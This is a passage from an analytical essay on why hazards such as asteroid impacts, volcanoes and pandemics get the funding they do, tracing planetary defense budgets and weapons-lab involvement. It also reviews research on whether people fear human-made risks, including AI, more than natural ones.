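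The government did not hand out this money at random, so counties that received a lot of it may have differed from others in ways not accounted for in the analysis. It also spent far less on preparedness than on relief, and a small gain in votes from a small programme is hard to detect. The $15 figure comes from floods, storms and other disasters frequent enough to count, so it can't be applied to asteroids. The political argument probably applies more strongly to asteroids, though. A voter whose street floods every ten years might notice that a new levee held. No living person has seen a 140-metre asteroid strike, and if a spacecraft deflected one, the public would know only if astronomers told them.

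### Volcanoes and pandemics

Having no owner is probably not the main reason for the shortage, because hazards without owners differ in how short of money they are, and some are worse off than asteroids.

The US Geological Survey proposed a national early warning system for volcanoes in 2005, the same year as the asteroid mandate. Congress didn't authorise it until 2019. The authorisation allowed up to $55 million over five years, but a later law has to provide the money. Around that time, the agency's whole volcano programme received about $30 million a year to monitor 161 volcanoes. NASA's planetary defense office had more than four times as much in 2023.

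Preparing for large volcanic eruptions gets less money than defending against asteroids, even though eruptions appear to be the greater danger. In *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare* (2022), Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani argued that large eruptions are hundreds of times more likely in the next century than asteroid and comet impacts of comparable effect. They put the chance of an eruption big enough to disturb the world's climate at about one in six this century, and noted that no coordinated programme prepares for one. Asteroids may get more money partly because the problem seems solvable. "This is a problem we know how to solve," Mainzer told other asteroid scientists in 2023. Nobody knows how to stop an eruption, but monitoring lets people leave in time, and governments could store food or plan for failed harvests. The difference in what can be done therefore does not fully justify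 the difference in funding.

Preparing for natural pandemics costs far more. In a 2022 analysis for the G20, the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparation, including about $10.5 billion in additional international aid. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created that year to help close the gap, started with around $2 billion to spend over several years. The International Monetary Fund had just estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

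This case is harder for the theory to explain than volcanoes, since a wealthy industry supports pandemic preparedness. But vaccine makers earn most when governments buy doses during an outbreak. They have much less to gain from a laboratory in a poor country that detects the outbreak early and ends it, which is the kind of work the fund was meant to pay for. The money also fell short while the pandemic was still going on, so recent experience of a hazard doesn't guarantee steady funding.

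### Is "underfunded" the right word?

A programme that lacks the money to meet a legal target doesn't necessarily deserve more, because Congress might have chosen a bad target. The 2003 NASA study that recommended the 140-metre threshold estimated that a survey would cost between $236 million and $397 million, depending on the design, and found that the benefits greatly exceeded the cost. NEO Surveyor costs at least four times as much, so the comparison of costs and benefits needs to be redone.

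The impact rates given earlier allow a rough estimate of the telescope's benefit, which is finding the remaining objects about twenty years sooner than ground telescopes would. A 140-metre object would cause a little over 10,000 casualties on average and hits Earth every 11,000 to 25,000 years, so the average toll is at most about one casualty a year worldwide. Half of these objects are still unfound, so finding them twenty years sooner would save about ten lives at most, even if every casualty is a death and every deflection succeeds. At $10 million a life, slightly less than American agencies now use, that benefit is worth about $100 million, while the telescope costs $1.6 billion.

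The answer is different for larger objects, those 300 to 500 metres across, which strike once every 64,000 to 130,000 years or more. Suppose that one strike would kill five million people and that a quarter of these objects remain unfound. Both figures are guesses. Warning that came twenty years earlier would then save 200 to 400 lives on average, worth $2 billion to $4 billion, and the telescope would be worth its cost. It would not be if a strike killed only one million people.

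But only about 4 percent of those lives would be American. A government that counted only American lives would receive benefits worth at most $160 million for its $1.6 billion, and would be right not to build the telescope. The case that the survey is underfunded is therefore much stronger from the world's point of view than from the American taxpayer's, as one would expect when a single country pays for a public good.

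The result also depends on whether future generations count. Jason Matheny included them in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) and estimated that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids could save years of life at $2.50 each. The cost per year is so low because the estimate counts everyone who could live later if extinction were prevented. Almost any reduction in the risk of extinction looks cheap by this method, so the estimate is a better argument for taking extinction seriously than for putting asteroids first.

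In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He judged that humanity handles asteroids and comets better than any other such risk. He estimated a one in a million chance that they will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, compared with one in 10,000 each for supervolcanoes and natural pandemics.

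Ord and the auditors can both be right, partly because they are discussing different asteroids. The ones that might end civilisation are several kilometres across, and astronomers have found nearly all of them, largely because of the 1998 mandate. The auditors were writing about 140-metre objects, which could destroy a city or a small country but not humanity. Ord was also comparing the programme with others, and even the best of them could miss its deadline by twenty years. Someone who accepts both judgements should probably want NASA to finish NEO Surveyor, since it has already spent much of the cost, and the next new dollar to go to volcanoes.

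## Who gains from planetary defense, and how did that shape it?

Work to prevent asteroid impacts may give astronomers new telescopes, weapons designers a reason to keep designing weapons, and spacecraft builders contracts. These groups are small and each has a lot at stake, so by Olson's reasoning they should have more influence over planetary defense than the billions of people it protects.

Astronomers and engineers brought the subject to Congress. In 1989 Chapman and another astronomer, David Morrison, published a popular book with a chapter on impacts, and Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff. The professional society of American aerospace engineers then lobbied for a better search. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to hold two workshops, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on deflecting or destroying them. The group that Morrison chaired for the first workshop proposed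 Spaceguard, a network of six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run.

Critics suspected the astronomers of wanting money for their telescopes, but they got little from the government. As late as 1998 NASA was paying only a quarter of the costs of Spacewatch, a search programme at the University of Arizona, and private donors paid most of the rest. Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker reported receiving nothing from NASA in the year they helped discover the comet that later hit Jupiter. The Planetary Society supported other asteroid hunters for more than a decade. Its members were paying for a public good, which fits the exception that Olson made for philanthropy. Some enthusiasts also hope for wealth from asteroids. On its *Planetary Defense* page, the National Space Society says that asteroids "can make us rich" and asks for donations to help it lobby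 Congress.

### Los Alamos, January 1992

NASA held the second workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. The workshop covered ways to track, inspect, land on, irradiate, deflect and destroy an approaching object (Canavan, Solem and Rather, 1993, *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception Workshop*). Many of the participants had worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a programme to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had dissolved the month before the workshop, and the programme's future was in doubt.

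Morrison (2003) described the meeting in a memoir of Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb. The meeting opened with a report by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, who argued that any object more than 4 metres across would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact. Wood estimated that such impacts happened about once a year and caused an average of $60 million in damage and hundreds of deaths annually. Morrison and Eugene Shoemaker told the meeting that objects this small do not get through the atmosphere, but nobody asked them a question, and the weapons scientists went on to give the talks they had prepared. Most of these talks were about shooting down 4-metre asteroids. Because astronomers could spot such objects only at the last moment, interceptors would have to be kept ready on the launch pad.

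The astronomers were right, because hundreds of deaths a year would have added up to thousands within two decades, and people would have noticed. In *Preparing for Planetary Defense*, Air Force major Lindley Johnson (1995) reported that military satellites had detected at least 136 explosions in the atmosphere since 1975, and that there was no record of an asteroid ever killing anyone.

Wood's mistake was convenient because a 4-metre asteroid is about the size of a long-range missile, and shooting it down would take much the same technology. Morrison wondered whether this was a coincidence. But most of the speakers were new to the subject, and Chapman says they had received Wood's analysis as their starting point, so they may have trusted it. Morrison found them more willing to consider other ideas in private.

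Teller's own plan was broader. In an after-dinner speech, he said gathering knowledge about asteroids should come first, followed by practice on those that pass closer than the Moon, with or without nuclear explosives. He wanted other countries to pay more than half the cost because he thought their criticism would then be more constructive. He also suggested the largest asteroids might require a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed.

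The organisers made reporters more suspicious by keeping them out. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" *Time*'s *Look Out* reported an accusation that Star Wars scientists were using asteroids to save their jobs. It also quoted Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who complained that his opponents disliked talking about very large amounts of energy and so "wanted to ignore the problem".

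### The compromise at Erice

Teller soon accepted that small asteroids were not the problem, and by January 1993 he had also accepted a search with ground-based telescopes, though he still wanted experiments. That spring Pete Worden, an Air Force colonel who had worked on Star Wars, organised a meeting in Erice, Sicily, and invited Russian weapons experts, reporters and critics of Star Wars.

The participants agreed that the threat was real and that the world needed something like Spaceguard, but they disagreed about Teller's demand for nuclear tests on real asteroids and comets. Teller argued that engineers needed the data before an emergency, and that governments would take a long time to agree on any use of nuclear explosives in space, so they should start now. Worden, Shoemaker and the other astronomers opposed him. In the last minutes, the participants settled on a statement that studies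 of possible defenses should continue, but that "many of us" believed building and testing could wait for a specific threat, because the technology would improve. According to Morrison, nearly everyone except Teller held this view.

Worden's opposition shows that people with military careers did not all want the same thing. Teller found a more receptive audience in September 1994 at Chelyabinsk-70, a closed Russian city where 15,000 people worked on nuclear weapons and were looking for other work. At a meeting in California in 1995, he proposed experimenting on passing asteroids by slicing them up with tungsten knives and using nuclear explosives on those too large or tough to cut. No government has carried out the nuclear experiments.

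The weapons laboratories' interest probably hurt the astronomers at first. Chapman thinks NASA kept its distance partly because of the controversy over Teller and the public's tendency to laugh at the subject. The agency printed few copies of the two workshop reports and issued no press release. It had reportedly found $1.5 million for asteroid searches in 1992, but less than $500,000 remained when it distributed the money the next year.

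### Did the astronomers' stories lead to weapons?

In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, gave a different account of why the two groups came together. She argued that the astronomers had described asteroids through stories in which technology saves the world. Such stories have to end with somebody destroying or diverting the threat, and weapons were the obvious means. In Mellor's view, this "narrative imperative" drew the astronomers towards military solutions despite their misgivings and helped to make weapons in space look legitimate.

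Some evidence supports Mellor's argument. The astronomers took the name Spaceguard from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, and Johnson cited another Clarke novel when listing ways to move an asteroid. The argument could also explain why astronomers who left Los Alamos dismayed kept meeting the weapons scientists, and why Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller.

But Morrison and Chapman describe a good deal of resistance. Chapman asked the organisers to remove his name from the Los Alamos report, and at Erice the astronomers refused to endorse nuclear tests. Their accounts are not independent, because both men took part in these disputes, had reputations to protect, and drew on the same unpublished manuscript, but the wording of the Erice statement supports what they say.

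The meetings also have simpler explanations. Congress had ordered NASA to study deflection, and the weapons laboratories knew most about nuclear explosives. The military also had money and equipment, and Worden helped find funding for some of the telescopes. Fiction may have made a military role easier to imagine, but the astronomers had these practical reasons to cooperate. They did so without accepting the nuclear programme that Teller wanted.

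### Officers without a budget

Johnson told the Defense Department that it would benefit from planetary defense because tracking asteroids would improve the Air Force's tracking of satellites, and developing deflection technology would give the department useful experience. He added that using a handful of the warheads being retired under arms control treaties might be the quickest way to build a defense.

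In *Air Force and NASA Activities To Address The Threat of Asteroid/Comet-Earth Impacts*, a paper written at the Air War College in 1999–2000, Kiziah found that planners at Air Force Space Command had repeatedly tried to budget for asteroid searches and that the service's leaders had turned them down each time. The Air Force was spending about $250,000 a year on the searches, out of a science and technology budget of $1.2 billion. Senior managers at the Air Force and NASA disliked even the phrase "NEO threat" (NEO stands for near-Earth object). The Air Force justified its programme as a way to get better at spotting hostile satellites, and NASA justified its own as research into the origins of the solar system.

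The Air Force's small programme to find near-Earth objects succeeded because it could use technology from the larger effort to track satellites. The LINEAR survey in New Mexico used a camera that the Air Force had developed for that effort, and from March 1998 it made more than 70 percent of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects.

Planetary defense therefore appealed to a few officers but not to the Air Force as a whole, which had larger missions to pay for. Johnson went on to lead NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office and co-wrote, with Landis and Fast, a history of the agency's search, *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. In 2021 Garretson, a former Air Force strategist, was still using *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 24* to urge Congress to legislate on the mission.

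### Warhead parts kept for asteroids

The weapons laboratories had more success in keeping hardware. *Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons complex, takes old warheads apart. The agency had declared surplus one warhead type's canned subassemblies, major components that can contain highly enriched uranium, and planned to start taking them apart in fiscal 2015. In 2013 it took them off the schedule until senior officials could decide whether they might be useful against an asteroid.

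The laboratories had called this component an "irreplaceable national asset". Los Alamos and Livermore, California's nuclear weapons laboratory, were also helping with the evaluation, so the advice on whether to keep the parts came partly from organisations that wanted to keep them. They did have a technical case for doing so. According to the figures Johnson gives, a 200-kilogram projectile could deflect a 100-metre asteroid if it struck far enough away, but a 1-kilometre asteroid would require a 100-kiloton nuclear explosion.

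The agency kept some old components for possible use against asteroids, but GAO reports that it held others to refurbish weapons or as a reserve of uranium. Not everyone in the weapons complex gained. Contractors at the Tennessee plant that dismantles these components feared they would run out of work and have to lay people off.

### How the budget grew fortyfold

NASA spent under $4 million on planetary defense in 2009 and about $150 million ten years later. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars, from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. DART is the 2022 deflection test.

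| Fiscal year | White House request | Actual | Of which DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | 40 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | 98 |

Dreier points out that the arguments for searching were the same in 2005, when Congress set the 140-metre target, as in 2010, when the White House first asked for much more money, so he looks for a political cause. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid instead. The same budget request proposed raising the search budget from under $4 million to about $20 million, and described asteroids as possible destinations. The request for 2014 doubled that figure.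 By then NASA wanted to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit, and it had to find a suitable one.

Dreier attributes the later growth to the needs of the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own to manage. DART gave it one, and Congress began paying for the mission in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it.

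The budget figures fit this account well. Congress provided $10 million more than the White House requested in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018. DART accounts for about 86 percent of the budget growth between 2016 and 2019. In 2018, DART's budget rose by $25 million while spending on the search for asteroids fell by $9 million. That would be odd if fear of an impact were driving the increase. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history, also attributes the early growth to the plan for a human mission. Dreier campaigns for planetary defense, so he had no obvious reason to play down how persuasive the arguments for it were.

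At the time of the 2022 cuts, JPL had two other large missions, so it depended on the NEO Surveyor telescope less than the Maryland laboratory had depended on DART. DART, whose builder needed it more, did better, but two projects cannot establish a rule.

Dreier's explanation is weakest on the link between the laboratory and Congress, which he infers from the timing and calls only likely. Members of Congress may also have thought a deflection test was a sensible next step. A 2010 National Research Council report had explained what larger budgets could achieve, and Dreier accepts that it helped.

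The Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013 is another possible cause. NASA's page for its official history, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, 2022), connects the explosion with the agency's decision to take on planetary defense in 2016. Dreier replies that the White House had already settled its 2014 request when the object exploded. That rules out Chelyabinsk as the cause of the 2014 increase, but not of later ones. Public support is a less convincing explanation. The National Academies cite a 2019 poll in which 62 percent of respondents backed planetary defense, but they also describe this support as consistent, and consistent support cannot by itself explain a sudden rise.

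The search budget also lasted longer than the human asteroid mission, the plan that had first enlarged it. The government abandoned the mission in 2017, and spending on the search dipped the next year but reached $59 million in 2019. The mission probably explains the initial increase better than it explains the continued funding.

### The power to aim an asteroid

A system for deflecting asteroids could itself become a hazard. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless one onto one. This problem became known as the deflection dilemma. Founders Pledge traces the idea to a 1964 book, but the astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous.

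Sagan and Steven Ostro, a JPL scientist, acknowledged that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, though not many times harder. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids up to a kilometre across that crossed the Earth's orbit, and only about one per century would pass close enough to the Earth to be steered into it. Nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could, for example, turn the asteroid 1991 OA towards the Earth in 2070. But a full survey would find some 2,000 such asteroids, twenty times as many, so an attacker might wait only a few years for a suitable one. Sagan and Ostro knew of no other way to destroy civilisation with a small number of nuclear weapons.

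Sagan and Ostro put the chance of discovering a large asteroid on a collision course during the twenty-first century at one in 5,000. If a deflection system would stop every such impact, and an attack using the system would do as much harm as a natural impact, then building it early makes the world safer only if the chance of an attack is below one in 5,000 per century. They thought the chance was probably much higher, and pointed out that Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany itself in 1945. But they gave no estimate of the chance of an attack, and the comparison depends on it.

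They advised carrying out the survey but developing deflection only after finding a threat, since astronomers would probably have decades of warning. The surveys have strengthened this argument for large asteroids. The known ones have been ruled out as threats and only about 5 percent are still to be found, so the risk is now perhaps one in 100,000. A deflection system kept ready for these objects would be worth having only if the risk of its misuse were even lower. A large comet with only a few months' warning would be an exception, but Sagan and Ostro thought that a defense against comets was beyond the world's means.

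Deflection also had supporters who stood to gain from it. Sagan and Ostro were not surprised that the idea appealed to parts of the defense establishment when budgets were falling, and they complained that the Los Alamos workshop had produced no clear statement of the dangers. A standing deflection system would be a man-made hazard, and the organisations that built and ran it would probably defend it.

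Founders Pledge replied in 2024 that asteroids would make poor weapons. Besides the drawbacks described earlier, steering an asteroid into the Earth takes more precision than deflecting one, because almost any other path misses. The reply also quotes a RAND study of space weapons, which estimated that an attacker could find a suitable small asteroid within a month or two but would then have to wait months for it to arrive. Any state able to do this could build simpler weapons sooner and for less money.

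This answer is strong for governments that want to win a war, but weaker for the attacker Sagan and Ostro feared most, who would not care which country the asteroid hit or what happened afterwards. Founders Pledge argues that such a person would find engineered diseases cheaper and easier to use. That seems right, but it makes asteroids less frightening only because a worse threat exists. Founders Pledge also expects other countries to notice the attempt, whereas Sagan and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to watch for nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, some of them perhaps hidden behind the asteroid.

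Better monitoring and advance notice of any deflection would reduce the danger on either view. Sagan and Ostro considered international control "wildly unrealistic" in 1994. Founders Pledge suggests that countries could at least share the exact path they plan to move an asteroid along. After the alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin called in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026) for international agreements that governments could activate as soon as they needed them.

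## Do people fear human-made dangers more than natural ones?

The organised defenders of a technology lose some of their advantage once many voters pay attention to it. If people fear and resent human-made hazards more than natural ones, public opinion could therefore offset some of the influence of utilities, laboratories and AI companies. Most experiments find that people judge the same harm more severely when humans caused it. But the harms in these experiments are usually small, and people who dread a technology do not always want the government to restrict it.

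### Which technologies people dread

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk society accepts. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance between benefits and deaths by trial and error, so the death rate from an established technology would show what people tolerate. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. His assumption is doubtful, because people may put up with a danger they don't know about or can't reduce. Reactors and asteroids are also both involuntary risks for most of the people they endanger, so the distinction does little to explain why people might fear one more than the other.

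In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies. Some rated the benefits and others the risks, and everyone scored each item on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and whether people took it voluntarily. Many of these characteristics were correlated, and two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the items. One, which the researchers called "dread", was high for hazards that kill many people at once, are usually fatal and provoke a gut reaction. The other, "unknown risk", was high for hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. In a related study by the same group, League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30, while experts on risk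 ranked it twentieth.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. Their participants ranked the risks in much the same order as the original group, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Nuclear power came second, after handguns. Participants rated it the most involuntary, least controllable, newest and most dreaded item on the list, and the most likely to kill when something went wrong. They rated only commercial aviation as more likely to kill many people at once. The sample was small, but the close agreement after 35 years suggests that the original ranking was not specific to Oregon in the 1970s.

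Both studies used a list of human activities, from swimming to surgery, so neither compared a technology with a natural hazard. An asteroid impact would also be involuntary, catastrophic and beyond any individual's control. If those features fully explained dread, people would dread asteroids about as much as reactors. To test whether human causation matters in itself, a study would have to hold the harm constant and change only the cause.

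### The same harm with a different cause

*Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on this question. Participants judged the same bad outcome, such as a number of dead birds, to be worse when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. The researchers concluded that people's existing feelings about a hazard influence how they interpret new facts about it. This would make it hard for a utility to reassure the public with safety statistics.

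In *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?*, Rudski, Osei and colleagues (2011) asked 185 people, mostly students, to compare ten pairs of misfortunes. The two misfortunes in each pair had the same outcome, but one had a mainly natural cause and the other a mainly artificial one. In all ten pairs, more people preferred the natural cause than the artificial one. When the outcome was the evacuation of a town, 115 people preferred a volcano as the cause, 9 preferred an accident at a power plant, and the rest had no preference.

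Fear alone does not explain these choices. Participants thought lightning was scarier than a downed power line by 127 to 27, yet 86 would rather be burned by the lightning and only 28 by the line. The pairs were not perfectly matched, however. One compared a dog bite with a stabbing, which most people would object to partly because the attacker means to hurt them. Reactor operators, virologists and AI developers don't intend the accidents that people fear, so comparisons in which nobody intends the harm are more useful.

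It is also unclear whether these results apply to the largest disasters. *The Risks We Dread* asked people how much they would fear an event expected to kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week. Fear rose between 10 and 100 deaths but not between 100 and 1,000. The pattern was the same for a disease, poisonous fumes from a factory and an earthquake. If fear levels off that early, the prospect of human extinction may frighten people little more than a local disaster, whether the cause is an asteroid or an AI system. The experiments on natural and human causes involved dead birds and injuries, or at most a few dozen deaths, so they cannot show whether the cause still matters when everyone might die.

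### Why the cause might matter

People probably fear human-made dangers more partly because they can blame someone for them. Rudski and colleagues asked a second group of 91 people which version of each misfortune outraged them more. When the misfortune was an evacuation, 74 chose the one caused by a power plant accident and 2 chose the one caused by a volcano. *Action tendencies and characteristics of environmental risks* reports an experiment in which 400 people were given descriptions of environmental dangers and asked how much they favoured each of 31 possible responses. Dangers caused by humans produced more aggressive responses, especially when a single person or organisation was responsible. A company that runs a reactor or trains an AI model should therefore attract more anger than millions of drivers whose exhaust does the same amount of damage.

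But people may also blame the victims of human-caused disasters. Zagefka, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *Donating to disaster victims*, found in four studies that people were more willing to give after natural disasters than after human-caused ones. In the first study, 76 people read about an island where a storm had broken the dams, raising the risk of famine. Some read that the dams were sound but the storm was exceptional, while others read that officials had stolen money meant for building the dams. Willingness to donate averaged 5.3 out of 7 in the first group and 4.6 in the second. Later studies traced the difference partly to a belief that victims of human-caused disasters are more to blame and do less to help themselves. In the island study, participants may also have worried that officials would steal their donations. A human cause may therefore make people angrier without making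 them more willing to pay for relief.

People may also react more strongly to human-made dangers because someone could have acted differently. *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025) tested this with 3,031 people playing for real money. Each player was paired with a stranger and chose between a cautious option, which paid a fixed sum, and a greedy one, which paid more unless both players chose it, in which case neither got anything. Separately, a random draw wiped out both players' earnings 40 percent of the time, so players could lose everything through greed or bad luck.

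Everyone then played again with a new partner and the same odds. Knowing the cause of the first loss was no help in choosing what to do next, but it still affected behaviour. Among greedy players who lost everything, 45 percent switched to the cautious option after learning that the players' choices were to blame, compared with 24 percent after learning that it was bad luck. About a third of those who didn't learn the cause switched. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because the choices affected what people earned. But players who lost through greed had helped to cause the loss and may have felt regret or guilt, so the result is better evidence of how a developer might behave after causing an accident than of how bystanders would react.

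Distrust of the people in charge could add to the fear of human-made hazards. Nobody manages an asteroid's orbit, but a reactor's safety depends on its operators, and outsiders can't easily check what they say. In a 1993 study, Slovic asked students how news reports about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. If the public reacts the same way, a company needs many years without incident to make up for one accident or cover-up.

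A belief that nature is benign may also make natural hazards seem less threatening. Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, asked 531 Germans how strongly they agreed with claims about nature, for example that nothing from it can be bad in principle. Those who agreed more strongly also saw more risk in human-made hazards, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation for hazards such as lightning and falls on mountain hikes was weaker, at 0.23, but still positive, so people with a romantic view of nature did not consider natural hazards safe. The human-made hazards, such as pesticides and sweeteners, all involved food, while the others had little in common, so attitudes to food may explain some of the difference.

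These explanations are hard to separate because the same accident can involve all of them. Rudski and colleagues found that some preference for natural causes remained after they accounted for blame and outrage, which is consistent with people believing that nature is benign. But the study used only ten pairs of misfortunes, so it had little power to tell the explanations apart.

### How benefits make a risk look smaller

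People who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it, even though the most useful technologies could well be the most dangerous. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues explained this in 2000 with what they called the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the benefits and the risks of a technology by their general good or bad feeling about it.

Two experiments tested the idea. In one, students judged the risks and benefits of various technologies, and some of the students worked under time pressure. Those who were hurried had less time to weigh each question separately, and they showed a stronger tendency to see low risk where they saw high benefit. In the other experiment, participants read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives that described only the risks or only the benefits. Their judgements of whichever one the text left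 out tended to shift as well. For example, people who read that nuclear power had high benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although the text did not mention safety.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between risk and benefit across their 30 items, which seems to contradict this. But one group rated the risks and another the benefits, whereas the affect heuristic concerns how the same person judges both. Natural events can also change people's feelings about unrelated risks. Västfjäll (2014), in *The affect heuristic, mortality salience, and risk*, surveyed 733 Swedes in the months after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Emotional reactions were linked to seeing more risk in everyday life, and to a closer relationship between perceived risks and benefits.

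Because of the affect heuristic, backers of a technology can reduce fear of it without making it safer. An AI company that persuades people its product saves them time may also persuade them that it is less dangerous. No one can do this for an asteroid, which has no benefits to advertise. People don't seem especially frightened of asteroids, although the same logic implies they should be, so a bad feeling about a hazard is probably not enough to make people think about it often.

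### Asteroids have wide but shallow support

*Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,329 American adults. Sixty percent said that monitoring asteroids and other objects that could hit the Earth should be a top priority for NASA, about the same as in 2018 (62 percent). Another 30 percent called it important but a lower priority. Only 12 percent gave top priority to sending astronauts to the Moon, and 11 percent to Mars.

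Similar shares of Democrats (64 percent) and Republicans (57 percent) considered asteroids a top priority, but about 70 percent of Democrats and about 30 percent of Republicans said the same of monitoring the climate. This pattern fits the idea that hazards become partisan when reducing them threatens someone's income, although American views on climate change also differ by party for other reasons.

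A Cornell University survey experiment, *Popular Impact* (Melamed, Rao and colleagues, 2023), examined the strength of support for asteroid defense more closely. It covered 2,971 people in the United States and Britain, five months after NASA's DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit. Only 28 percent had heard of the mission. Asked about funding for planetary defense, 53 percent wanted to keep it at its present level, 35 percent to raise it and 12 percent to cut it. Only 5 percent wanted a large increase.

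Before giving these answers, respondents read one of five short texts about planetary defense. Those who read that planetary defense would help the space industry or national security were more favourable by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A text about other government programmes that could use the money had no clear effect, but it did not name the programmes, so it was a weak test of what happens when asteroid telescopes compete with a popular mission.

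Respondents felt more strongly about how a deflection mission should work. They preferred that several countries run the mission together, launch it early and ram the asteroid instead of using a nuclear explosive. A mission with all three features scored 4.0 out of 5. Replacing the ramming spacecraft with a nuclear device lowered the score to about 3.3, and having one country act alone as well lowered it to 2.8. Distrust of nuclear technology seems to extend to using it against an asteroid. But respondents may also have preferred the method NASA had just tested, or worried about the treaties that restrict nuclear explosions in space.

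### Fear does not always mean wanting limits

Nuclear power shows how much opinion can change even when people still think a technology is dangerous. Gallup found that 44 percent of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025. The increase more likely reflects a change in perceived benefits than in the risks, which were still involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Demand for electricity was rising, and some people who worried about the climate had come to see nuclear power as part of the solution.

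Fox-Glassman and Weber also asked participants how much safer each activity would have to become before its risk was acceptable. In the 1978 study, people had wanted the largest risk reductions for the activities they thought riskiest. In the later study, that link was not statistically significant. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but considered their current risk roughly acceptable. They wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, and cars between five and eight times safer. The sample was too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the results show that researchers can't infer people's support for a rule from how dangerous they rate an activity.

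In a Pew survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fifty-eight percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. About six in ten had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, but a similar share doubted that the government could regulate it effectively, so distrust of companies may not help regulators much.

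Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, and only 15 percent were more concerned than excited. Three quarters expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. The affect heuristic could explain part of the experts' optimism, because people who gain from a technology may find its risks easier to dismiss. Some experts may also have better reasons for optimism because they know more about AI. The people governments consult most often about AI are unusually likely to benefit from it.

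### From opinion to political action

Public concern about reactors and AI models could give politicians a reason to resist the companies that build them. These hazards have identifiable owners, and people are more willing to act against a single culprit than against a hazard that arises by chance. But someone still has to organise the public, and the companies can ease people's fears by pointing to the technology's benefits.

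Polls are a poor guide to whether this will happen, because respondents don't have to give anything up. Pew's respondents could call as many NASA projects as they liked a top priority, so nobody had to choose between a Moon landing and an asteroid survey. Polls that measure concern also don't show whether people would change their vote, give money or still care a month later. A politician may know that most voters want stricter AI rules and still expect to lose more by offending the industry. Ballot measures, such as those on data centers in 2026, provide better evidence because voters' choices have consequences.

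Support for asteroid defense is even less likely to produce a movement, because there is usually nobody to be angry with. Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi* suggests that voters' enthusiasm may help explain why both parties in Congress back the programme. But when NASA proposed a cut to the NEO Surveyor telescope in 2022, the telescope's supporters had someone to blame. Republicans on the House science committee wrote to NASA's administrator that the agency had failed to carry out the search Congress had ordered.

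## Who has to prove that a hazard is real, or that an activity is safe?

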